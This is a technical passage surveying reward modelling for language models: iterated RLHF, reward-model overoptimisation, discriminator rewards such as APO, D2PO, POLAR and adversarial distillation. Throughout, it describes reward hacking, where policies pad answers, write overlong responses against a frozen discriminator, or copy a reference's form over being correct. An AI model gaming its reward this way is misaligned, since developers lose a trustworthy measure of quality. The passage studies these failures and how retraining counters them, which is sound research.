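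The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction for iterated RLHF. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that distances add up. Each round contributes (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), so the total is

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k in total. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The gain comes from using each reward model for only a short distance, before its errors have much effect. The OpenAI researchers did not test this prediction.

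### Four rounds with simulated labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model in place of human labellers. They used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and models for simulating human feedback. Their policy had 410 million parameters and started from an SFT model. Each round had three steps:

1. The policy from the previous round wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one.
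2. A new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learned from the comparisons.
3. The policy trained against the resulting reward for 6,000 steps of PPO.

The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so a policy with a KL divergence of 200 from its starting point lost only 0.02 from its reward. The penalty therefore did little to prevent overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions and repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

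In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds did much better. When the researchers kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy from the SFT model each round, the gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed from round to round. The gains levelled off after about three rounds.

Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, which influence training the most. So Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, after rescaling them to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point, so retraining had reduced overoptimisation but not eliminated it.

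### Which comparisons to keep

By the fourth round, the researchers had four sets of 1,000 comparisons. They tested three ways of using them: training the reward model on the latest set only, on all four sets, or on 250 comparisons sampled from each. In all three cases, they restarted the policy from the SFT model and used only the newest reward model.

All three methods kept the gold score above zero at distances where the first round had collapsed. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from every round was slightly better than using only the latest set. It made little further difference whether the sample covered every instruction once.

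The method that used only the latest set had 1,000 comparisons, as in the first round, so its improvement came from comparing a later policy's outputs. The advantage of keeping all the comparisons is harder to interpret, because by the fourth round that reward model had four times as much data. The first round's 1,000 comparisons were also below the threshold of about 2,000 in the OpenAI experiments, although that threshold may differ for other models. A run with 4,000 comparisons of the SFT model's outputs would have shown how much of the benefit came from quantity alone.

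Keeping old comparisons adds no labeling cost, since the developer has already paid for them. It only increases computation, because the reward model processes 10,000 comparisons over four rounds instead of 4,000. This extra computation is minor when the reward model is much smaller than its policy.

### Which reward model to optimise

Each round also leaves behind an old reward model. Wolf and colleagues tried combining all the models so far by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights into a single model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone, and none matched training one model on all the comparisons. The first two methods also require running every reward model on every response.

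Averaging the scores of old and new reward models can bring back errors that the new models have corrected. Suppose the first model gives a padded answer a score of 3.0, and three later models, trained on data that includes such answers, each give it −0.5. The average is 0.375, so the policy may still gain by padding. Taking the lowest score gives −0.5 and removes the incentive, but a good answer then gets a low score if any one model underrates it.

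Larger reward models improved the results. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the best method by the fourth round.

### Where the policy restarts

The starting point for each round made a large difference. Restarting from the SFT model discards what the policy has learned, but the new reward model carries over information from earlier rounds. Continuing from the latest policy saves that progress, along with any bad habits. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, which sets the new starting weights to

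(1 − η) × previous starting weights + η × latest trained weights,

where η is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means continuing from the latest policy.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable. Policies that continued training without restarting overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The compromise improved steadily on average but did not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely. It worked considerably better with the larger reward model.

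Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's outputs had become less varied. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Suppose an overoptimised policy pads 999 of every 1,000 answers. In a batch of 256 responses, the number they used, the chance of finding at least one unpadded answer is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. In the other 77% of batches, even a perfect reward model has no unpadded answer to reward. If the SFT model pads half its answers, a batch sampled from it contains about 128 unpadded ones.

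The lack of variety probably makes the new comparisons less informative too. If both responses to an instruction are padded, the label shows which padded response is better but gives no direct evidence that an unpadded one would be better still. Deploying several versions of the policy, as Bai and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

These results also show the limits of the OpenAI prediction. Its formula assumes that each round starts from the previous round's policy, which was the least successful option here. It also assumes that a fixed distance is divided into short rounds, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, which took the first well past its peak. Continuing from the latest policy might work better if each round stopped earlier.

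### When retraining reinforces an error

Repeated retraining may not converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that gives conditions under which it converges to a reward model that further retraining would leave unchanged. One condition is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, as in the earlier two-style example, where a fully optimised policy switched from producing almost all B to almost all A.

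Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can strengthen the errors that a policy exploits. The policy's outputs determine what the reward model learns next, but standard training ignores this influence. In a small simulation with a known true reward, the policy first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving correct scores for new outputs. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, because fitting the latest outputs can then make it less accurate about others.

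Their remedy adds a correction to each response's reward, based on how the response's score would change if the reward model were trained on it. If the reward model gives a response 2.0 and its true value is 0.5, training would lower the score, so the correction is negative. An underrated response gets a positive correction. The true value is normally unknown, so a second version estimates the correction from the last two reward models. In its simplest form, if a response's score fell from 2.0 to 1.6 at the latest update, the correction is −0.4 times a chosen weight.

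Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a one-billion-parameter language model. Another language model compared each version's answers with those from standard iterated RLHF on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, it preferred the first version's answers 63.2% of the time and the second's 54.6%. The first version had access to the simulated labeller's preferences when choosing responses, and in practice a developer would have to pay for those preferences. The researchers also trained only the final layer of their reward model, and the problem is most likely to occur with such limited models.

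### The cost of another round

For the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Comparing two written answers takes longer than comparing two short clips. If each comparison takes a minute, a round of 1,000 takes about 17 hours of work. One round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment took about nine hours on a single graphics processor, excluding evaluation.

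Collecting more comparisons of the initial policy's outputs soon brings diminishing returns. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, provided the policy is allowed to move far enough to use them. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons then raises the gain by only 12%. This relationship fitted the results well in experiments with up to 300,000 simulated comparisons.

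The theory behind the formula assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing their quality. Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption because earlier labels shape the policy that writes the next responses. New rounds can therefore yield more than the formula predicts, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a mixture including later outputs did better than an equal number of early ones.

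The same theory suggests stopping training earlier, which takes fewer labels than another round. The KL divergence that a reward model can support grows only with log M, so 1,000 comparisons justify a divergence of about 7 at most. That figure does not apply directly to PPO, which uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. But Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies went past 200, and stopping them sooner would have avoided the collapse without new labels for the reward model. The developer would still need a few labels to find out when to stop.

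Further rounds add less as the policy improves. The simulated gains levelled off after three rounds, and under the OpenAI formula the fourth adds only 42% as much as the second. The comparisons also become harder. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early models' outputs, but on only 67% of those from the weekly rounds. A developer with a fixed labelling budget therefore has good reason to fund a second and perhaps a third round, but less reason to fund a fourth.

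## First discriminator rewards for language models: APO, D2PO, Inverse-RLignment and POLAR

Iterated RLHF needs new human comparisons in every round, but a discriminator can be trained without them, using labels that record where each text came from. Researchers trained text generators against such a discriminator three years before RLHF was applied to GPT-2, but their networks were small and the training was fragile. From 2023, others tried again with pretrained language models, differing in which texts they used as positives and whether they kept retraining the discriminator.

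### SeqGAN and early text GANs

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *SeqGAN* that the gradients used to train an image generator make little sense for text, because they specify slight changes to the output, and the vocabulary probably has no token that matches such a change. They therefore treated each token as an action and used the discriminator's output as the reward, as in GAIL. A policy gradient needs only the score of each sampled text, so no gradient has to pass through the discriminator. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) describes the method as the original GAN objective optimised by policy gradient.

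SeqGAN's discriminator could score only finished texts, so SeqGAN valued a token in the middle of a sentence by completing the sentence several times from that point and averaging the discriminator's scores. If three completions score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the token gets a reward of 0.5. This takes a lot of computation. With 16 completions for each token but the last, a 20-token sentence requires 305 scores. GRPO avoids the extra completions by giving every token in a response the same advantage, but this doesn't show which tokens earned the reward.

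To train SeqGAN, Yu and colleagues first trained the generator to reproduce real text, then trained the discriminator on the generator's outputs, and then alternated between the two. SeqGAN beat ordinary next-token training on poems, speeches and music.

Two problems made text GANs hard to train. First, the reward can almost vanish. SeqGAN used the probability D itself as the reward, which, like −log(1 − D), barely differs between texts that the discriminator confidently rejects. Second, the generator can keep producing the same few outputs, a problem called mode collapse. SeqGAN had no KL penalty to keep the generator near its starting point, so a generator that found one high-scoring sentence could gain by repeating it until the next discriminator update.

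Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran into both problems in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*. In their question-answering experiments, the discriminator learned much faster than the generator, which stopped improving once the discriminator rejected almost all of its output. They also tried replacing sampling with a smooth approximation that lets gradients through, but the generator then either repeated one token or ended its answer immediately. They trained SeqGAN from random weights as a baseline, and it produced only random words, though they suspected that its small recurrent network was too weak for the task.

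### RLGAF: replacing the annotator and the reward model

Zhang and colleagues' main method, reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF), starts from pretrained language models for both the policy and the discriminator. The two models train in alternation. The discriminator learns to tell expert demonstrations from fresh policy responses, using a binary cross-entropy loss. It replaces both the annotators who rank responses and the reward model trained on their rankings. In the larger experiments, the policy trained with PPO and a KL penalty.

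The researchers compared RLGAF with SFT and RLHF on two versions of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. Human evaluators rated each model's answers to 30 prompts as good (+1), average (0) or bad (−1). The researchers then subtracted the original model's ratings, so the total could range from −60 to +60.

| Training | Samples | Pythia | Pythia, GPT4All version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 epochs | 9,314 | −21 | −2 |
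| SFT, 10 epochs | 9,314 | −14 | −9 |
| RLHF | 864 | −2 | 1 |
| RLHF | 1,632 | −5 | −3 |
| RLGAF | 150 | 4 | −1 |
| RLGAF | 570 | 2 | 5 |

RLGAF did best with the fewest samples, but the gains are small and the ratings unreliable. An answer could count as good even if it was factually wrong, so the test mostly measured fluency. On the same 30 prompts, GPT-4 gave −15 to an RLGAF model that people had given +4. GPT-4's ratings on 200 further prompts were more favourable to RLGAF. The two models trained on 570 samples got 3 and 11, while the RLHF models ranged from −48 to 2.

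Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLGAF learns quickly because its discriminator starts out weak and improves along with the policy, whereas a fully trained reward model is strict from the start. They did not run a frozen version of the discriminator, which would have tested this. They also recognised that the discriminator's training objective is wrong once the policy writes some good answers, because the discriminator must still separate these from the experts' answers and may rely on irrelevant differences to do so. To counter this, they trained the discriminator on far fewer samples and for fewer steps than the policy.

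### APO: adding human comparisons to the adversarial game

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps human preferences in the reward model's training data. In this method, APO, the policy tries to raise the average score of its own responses, while the reward model tries to widen the gap between those scores and the scores of "golden" answers. Left alone, the reward model could widen the gap using any difference at all, so a second term requires it to keep agreeing with human comparisons:

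loss = BT(golden answer over policy's answer) + β₂ × BT(preferred over dispreferred response).

BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, and β₂ sets the weight of the human comparisons. The first term uses source labels and the second uses quality labels.

The golden answers came from GPT-4, which answered 20,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The policy's answers to the same prompts were the negatives, and the human comparisons came from the same data. The policies had 7 billion parameters. The researchers tested each reward model on human comparisons that it had not seen:

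| Reward model's training data | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 against policy only | 56.6% |
| Both, first epoch | 66.7% |
| Both, third epoch | 67.6% |

A reward model trained only on source labels did slightly better than guessing, and the researchers judged it too poor for aligning a language model. Adding the same labels to human comparisons, however, raised agreement by almost four percentage points. GPT-4's answers were probably better than a 7-billion-parameter model's in most cases, so the source labels contained information about quality. The human comparisons then penalized the reward model for relying on features that people don't care about.

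The researchers found PPO too slow for their hardware, so they trained the policies in three simpler ways. The most effective was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score, so each step makes the better response more probable, relative to the reference model, and the worse one less probable. To produce the pairs, the policy generated four responses to each prompt and the reward model ranked them.

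With the ordinary reward model, the DPO policy beat its starting point on 68.9% of test prompts and lost on 14.9%, as judged by GPT-4. With the APO reward model, it won on 74.2% and still lost on 14.9%, so the improvement came from turning ties into wins. GPT-4 also wrote the golden answers, which may have helped APO. People who compared a sample of the responses also preferred the APO versions.

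These DPO results provide little evidence about retraining because the DPO runs kept the first APO reward model fixed. That model's negatives came from the policy before this training began. Only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of its four responses, ran for three epochs with a new reward model each time. APO's lead over ordinary rejection sampling grew with each epoch, but some of that lead must come from the GPT-4 answers, which the ordinary reward model was not trained on. A comparison run that kept the first APO reward model for all three epochs would have isolated the effect of retraining.

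The starting point for retraining the reward model did matter. The researchers normally trained each new reward model from the original language model. When they instead continued from the previous reward model, the second epoch's policy scored higher than one trained with a fresh reward model, but the third epoch failed. The continued reward model's predicted probabilities also matched how often people agreed with it less closely, with a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.031 for a fresh start. Wolf and colleagues found a similar advantage in restarting the policy.

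### D2PO: spending labels on the discriminator

A developer who can afford a few new quality labels during training can use the labelled pairs to train the policy directly through DPO, or to train a discriminator that then labels many more pairs without further annotation. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tested the second option in *D2PO*, hypothesising that a model needs less data to learn to judge responses than to learn to write them.

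D2PO, or discriminator-guided DPO, starts with a policy and a discriminator that have both learned from 1,600 labelled pairs. It then repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the discriminator decides which is better, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. This repeats many times.
2. From the recent pairs, the system picks those whose two scores are closest and sends them to the labeller. Picking pairs at random worked about as well.
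3. The discriminator trains on the new labels, and so does the policy.

The discriminator learns only from the labeller's quality judgements, not from its own, with the preferred response as the positive and the other as the negative. Policy training uses only which response won, so how far apart the scores are has no effect, unlike in GRPO.

Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with a version that spent the same number of labels on the policy alone. Their four synthetic tasks had a known reward, which stood in for the labeller:

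| Task | Labels bought during training | Labels from the discriminator | D2PO against labels on the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 1,000 | 16,000 | Reached the maximum sooner |
| Use as many of 30 given words as possible (Word Collector) | 4,000 | 64,000 | Higher reward |
| Write text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 2,000 | 64,000 | Higher reward |
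| Work out an arithmetic expression step by step | 2,000 | 32,000 | No clear advantage |

On Word Collector, D2PO needed 100 labels to reach a score that took 300 labels when only the policy was trained on them. Once the discriminator learns which words count, it can judge any response, but the policy must also learn to fit those words into one short text. In the arithmetic task, judging a solution requires checking every step, which may be nearly as hard as writing the solution. This would explain why the discriminator helped so little there, although the researchers say only that the gains may depend on the setting.

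They also tested D2PO on ordinary chat prompts with a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 supplied 500 labels, for $60 per run, and D2PO reached a higher reward than the alternative within that budget. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chat models' answers, neither method was consistently better.

Retraining was essential to these results. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and froze it. As the policy changed, the frozen model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses fell on most of the synthetic tasks, sometimes to about 50%, or chance. D2PO's discriminator had far fewer labels but stayed above chance and became more accurate on some tasks. In the chat experiment, where a strong existing reward model provided the labels, retraining helped earlier in training, but by less.

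Keeping the discriminator separate from the policy helped too. The DPO formula lets a policy serve as its own discriminator by using β log(π/π_ref) as the score. When the researchers tried this, training failed to converge on the noun and arithmetic tasks, and the policy did poorly on Word Collector, though it gave the best result on the likelihood task. They suspect that a policy trained on its own noisy labels gradually becomes a worse discriminator.

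### Inverse-RLignment: positives from the SFT model

RLGAF and APO both used text from a stronger source as positive examples. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, argue that this risks reward hacking, because the discriminator can learn the source's typical verbs and formatting instead of what makes its answers good. The problem should get worse as the policy's quality approaches the source's, because style then accounts for more of the remaining difference.

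They still use expert demonstrations, but only for SFT. The discriminator's positives are outputs from the fine-tuned model, and its negatives are outputs from the same model before fine-tuning. Both sets come from nearly the same network and share most of its tendencies. The discriminator is trained once and then frozen, and its logit is the reward.

The earlier two-style example, in which experts split 60/40 between styles A and B and the initial model splits 90/10, shows what this reward does. Suppose SFT moves the model to 70/30. The optimal discriminator's logits are then:

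- for A, log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25
- for B, log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10

The reward favours whatever SFT made more common. If the policy starts from the SFT model and trains on this reward with a KL penalty of weight 1, it ends at 38/62, continuing in the direction that SFT took and passing the experts' 60/40. Sun and van der Schaar call this extrapolating over the reward model. It is useful when SFT has moved the model only part of the way towards better answers, but it also amplifies any bad habit that the model picked up from the demonstrations. This choice of positives therefore removes only the stylistic differences that SFT failed to pass on.

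Sun and van der Schaar tested the method with GPT-4 demonstrations. They trained GPT-2 to be harmless and Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, to be helpful. For each prompt, the discriminator chose the best of many responses from the SFT model, and GPT-4 compared the choice with two alternatives:

| Compared with | Harmlessness: won / tied / lost | Helpfulness: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
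| The SFT model without selection | 68% / 15% / 18% | 93% / 4% / 3% |
| Selection by a reward model trained on preferences | 42% / 35% / 23% | 32% / 30% / 38% |

The discriminator needed no preference labels, yet it beat the preference-trained reward model on harmlessness and came close on helpfulness. It also beat discriminators that used GPT-4's text as positives, whether the negatives came from the initial model or the SFT model. All these results come from selecting among the SFT model's responses. The researchers did not train a policy against this reward, and reinforcement learning can move a policy to responses that the SFT model would almost never write.

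### GANPO: discriminators on hidden states

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, share the concern about stylistic differences. Their method, GANPO, trains the policy on preferences with DPO and uses discriminators to keep it close to its reference model, much as a KL penalty does. The policy and the reference model process the same responses from a preference dataset. One discriminator compares their final-layer hidden states on the preferred responses, and another does so on the dispreferred ones. For both discriminators, the reference model's states are the main positives and the policy's are the main negatives. The discriminators train alongside the policy.

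Hidden states are continuous, so the discriminators' gradients can flow directly into the policy. This avoids the obstacle that led SeqGAN to use reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues decided against using a stronger teacher as the source of positive examples because they expected the discriminator to separate the two models by superficial style and quickly become too confident to give a useful signal.

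On AlpacaEval, adding GANPO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 32.3% to 33.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gain depended on the discriminator's design. When the discriminator was a simple feed-forward network instead of a transformer, the smaller model's win rate was 27.5%, slightly below DPO alone. The policy also inherits the reference model's faults, because GANPO penalises it for moving away from them.

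### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

Each of the discriminators above learned to separate particular sets of outputs for a particular policy. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a method called POLAR to train one that judges whether any two responses came from the same policy. A reference answer can then specify the behaviour that the policy being trained should move towards.

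Each pre-training example starts with a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, mostly from ordinary pre-training text. One language model writes two continuations, and a different model writes a third. The first continuation serves as the reference, the second is the positive and the third is the negative. The reward model, r, reads the passage, the reference and one candidate together and returns a single score. It trains on the Bradley–Terry loss:

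loss = −log σ(r(reference, same model) − r(reference, different model)).

The models came from a pool of 184: 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints from the training of a single model. The data needed no human labels, so it could grow very large. POLAR-7B trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, and POLAR-1.8B trained on 0.94 trillion.

At this stage, POLAR can detect similarity but not which differences matter to people. Dou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response became the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst. Fine-tuning raised POLAR-1.8B's accuracy on a test of human preferences from 66.3% to 74.0%.

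In the test, POLAR was given the top-ranked response as a reference and had to predict which of two other responses people preferred. POLAR-7B's accuracy on science and technology questions was 81.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best competing reward model. POLAR's average advantage was much smaller. Skywork-Reward-27B, a conventional reward model with 15 times as many parameters as POLAR-1.8B, averaged 72.4% without a reference.

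The more important test was reinforcement learning, in which Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four policies on 1.25 million prompts, with reference answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. POLAR stayed frozen during training. With POLAR-7B, Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3, while a conventional 72-billion-parameter reward model raised it to only 49.6. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR-7B and to 67.2 with the larger reward model.

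POLAR had two advantages over its competitors, its pre-training and its reference answers. Further runs with InternLM3-8B as the policy help to separate them:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| PPO with a conventional reward model, same human rankings | 59.7 |
| PPO with a reward model that sees references but had no POLAR pre-training | 60.8 |
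| PPO with POLAR-7B | 63.2 |

A conventional reward model accounts for 3.2 points of the 6.7-point improvement, access to the references adds 1.0, and pre-training adds 2.4. Training this policy only to imitate the references did not improve it, so the gain came from how POLAR used them.

Reference answers have a drawback, which one of Dou and colleagues' own examples illustrates. The prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer, three. POLAR-7B's scores were:

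| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct answer in different words | −1.34 |
| Correct answer after spelling out the word and counting | −6.48 |
| Wrong answer in the reference's wording | −9.52 |

The ranking is sensible, but leaving out the working would raise a correct answer's reward by 5.1 points, while replacing a wrong answer with a correct one that shows its working would raise the reward by only 3.0. On this prompt, matching the reference's form can therefore raise the reward more than being right. A policy has no access to the reference, but over many prompts it could learn the length and format that references tend to have.

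### Frozen pre-training and its limits

| Method | Positives | Negatives | Discriminator | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGAF | Expert demonstrations | Policy's current outputs | Retrained | PPO |
| APO | GPT-4's answers and human-preferred responses | Policy's outputs and dispreferred responses | Retrained each epoch in the rejection-sampling test | DPO and simpler methods |
| D2PO | Responses the labeller prefers | The other response in each pair | Retrained as labels arrive | Labelling pairs for DPO |
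| Inverse-RLignment | SFT model's outputs | Initial model's outputs | Frozen | Best-of-n selection |
| POLAR | Same policy as the reference, then better-ranked responses | Different policy, then worse-ranked responses | Frozen | PPO |

Pre-training moves most of a discriminator's computation into a single run before any policy is trained. POLAR-7B took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly as much as 100 of the PPO runs Dou and colleagues did on their smaller policies, so pre-training makes sense only if many projects share the resulting model. Adapting POLAR to human preferences then took about 8 GPU-hours and 150,000 ranked examples, while the 72-billion-parameter competitor had learned from about 15 million comparisons. Discrimination should improve slowly with model size. In experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, the loss fell by about 9% for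 each tenfold increase.

A varied pool of policies should also make a frozen discriminator more robust, because a policy that changes during training is more likely to resemble one the discriminator was trained on. POLAR's PPO results are consistent with this. But none of the 184 models in its pool had been trained to raise POLAR's own score, and that kind of optimisation exposes a reward model's errors. The accuracy of the frozen reward model in the D2PO experiments fell to chance under similar optimisation, though that model was far smaller and had no such pre-training.

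Accuracy on a fixed set of human comparisons cannot show whether POLAR needs retraining during PPO. POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B did about equally well on the preference test, yet as rewards for Llama-3.1-8B they led to average scores of 52.7 and 56.3. A better test would measure POLAR's accuracy on the policy's own responses throughout a long PPO run and compare it with that of a copy retrained on those responses. Dou and colleagues varied POLAR's size, pre-training and use of references, but always kept it frozen during PPO.

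## Generative Adversarial Distillation: a discriminator retrained at every step

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), developed by Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research in 2025, updates the discriminator on the policy's latest responses at every step of reinforcement learning. POLAR kept its discriminator frozen because pre-training had already covered many policies. Ye and colleagues also ran a version of GAD with a frozen discriminator, a comparison missing from the RLGAF and APO experiments.

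Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If developers can see the teacher's probabilities for each token, they can train the small model to match them. Companies that sell access to their best models usually provide only text, so the standard alternative is SFT on the teacher's responses. SFT shows the small model what good responses look like but gives it no feedback on the responses it generates. GAD uses a discriminator to provide that feedback.

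### The objective

For each prompt x, GAD needs a teacher response y_T and a policy response G(x). The discriminator D gives each a score, and the two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

max over G, min over D: average of [ −log σ( D(y_T) − D(G(x)) ) ].

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's response as the preferred one. If the teacher's response scores 2.0 and the policy's response scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the policy learns to write a response that scores 1.5, the loss rises to 0.47. It reaches 0.69 when the two scores are equal.

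The teacher's score does not depend on the policy, so D(G(x)) alone can serve as the policy's reward. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average. The discriminator then trains on eight pairs, each containing one of these responses and the same teacher response.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* proves that the best possible score under this loss is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant for each prompt. GRPO removes the constant, so the earlier two-style example also applies to GAD. Optimising a frozen discriminator should make the policy overshoot the teacher, and frequent retraining should correct the overshoot.

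### Warmup and training

Ye and colleagues trained five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 200,000 prompts from a cleaned version of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to them. The method reuses these responses throughout training, so it never has to query the teacher about the policy's outputs.

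The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with a scalar head added. Training then has three stages:

1. The discriminator trains alone for 10 steps.
2. Both models warm up for one epoch, or one pass through the data. The policy learns to reproduce the teacher's responses, while the discriminator learns to score them above the policy's.
3. For two more epochs, the models train against each other. In each step, the policy writes eight responses to each of 256 prompts and updates on their scores, and the discriminator updates on the same responses.

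The whole run takes about 2,400 steps, of which about 1,600 are adversarial. During the adversarial steps, the policy generates about 3.2 million responses, all of which serve as negative examples for the discriminator. Training the 14-billion-parameter policy took 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Ye and colleagues built the loop on verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library.

The KL penalty has a weight of only 0.001. A response that has become 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of just 0.003. This does little to keep the policy from drifting, so the discriminator provides almost all of the constraint.

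### Results

To evaluate the policies, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the policy's from 1 to 10. The reported score is the policy's rating divided by the sum of the two ratings, times 100, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives scores on LMSYS prompts held out from training and the average over three other instruction sets (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna).

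| Policy | Test prompts | Original model | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | LMSYS | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| | Other sets | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LMSYS | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| | Other sets | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| | Other sets | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat SFT for all five policies on all four test sets, though the differences are modest. If GPT-4o scores its own answer 8 out of 10, the 1.5-point gap between GAD and SFT for the 14-billion-parameter policy is worth about half a mark. GAD's advantage was usually larger on the other sets, where SFT sometimes made the policy worse. The SFT policy shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD policy did, but scored lower. Ye and colleagues conclude that SFT memorises the teacher's local phrasing while GAD picks up its broader style.

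A toy experiment illustrates another difference between SFT and GAD. The teacher's outputs formed several clusters, but the policy could represent only one. SFT spread the policy across all the clusters and the gaps between them, while GAD concentrated it on an area it could match. Minimising the KL divergence from policy to expert tends to produce this behaviour.

Human annotators also compared the GAD versions of three policies with the original models and the SFT versions. GAD won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every case. GAD also beat SFT in seven of eight tests when Llama policies learned from Qwen2.5-14B, a weaker teacher that uses different tokens.

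Later studies have found less consistent gains. In reruns with Qwen2.5-7B and three other judges, *Persistent Negatives* found average improvements over the original model of between 0.6 and 2.7 points. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, used GPT-OSS-120B to judge the 3-billion-parameter policy. GAD had a higher average score than SFT (56.4 against 55.7) but beat the judge's reference answer on fewer prompts (50.1% against 54.7%). The original model beat the reference answer on 49.5% of prompts.

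### A frozen discriminator compared with online retraining

For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first trained the policy with SFT for one epoch. They held the policy fixed and trained the discriminator for two epochs to distinguish the policy's responses from the teacher's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and used its score as the reward for GRPO.

After about 300 steps, the policy began to hack the reward, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the training limit of 1,536. The teacher's responses averaged 329 tokens on the LMSYS test prompts. With online retraining, Ye and colleagues found no such growth in response length and report that training remained stable for thousands of steps, a count that must include the warmup.

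The density ratio explains how a small difference in length can lead to this result. Suppose 10% of the teacher's responses exceed 600 tokens, but only 5% of the policy's do after SFT. The optimal discriminator then gives a long response a reward of log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 and a shorter one log(0.90/0.95) = −0.05. Length is weak evidence that the teacher wrote a response, but the policy can easily learn to write longer ones.

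A frozen discriminator gives long responses a reward of 0.69 no matter how often the policy produces them. If 80% of the policy's responses become long, an updated discriminator gives long responses a reward of log(0.10/0.80) = −2.08 and shorter ones log(0.90/0.20) = 1.50, which pushes the policy back towards shorter responses.

Another weakness of real discriminators is that they must score responses unlike any in their training data. A policy that has just finished SFT would rarely write 1,300 tokens in reply to an ordinary question, so the frozen discriminator had few such long negatives to learn from. Online retraining adds these responses to the discriminator's training data as soon as the policy starts writing them.

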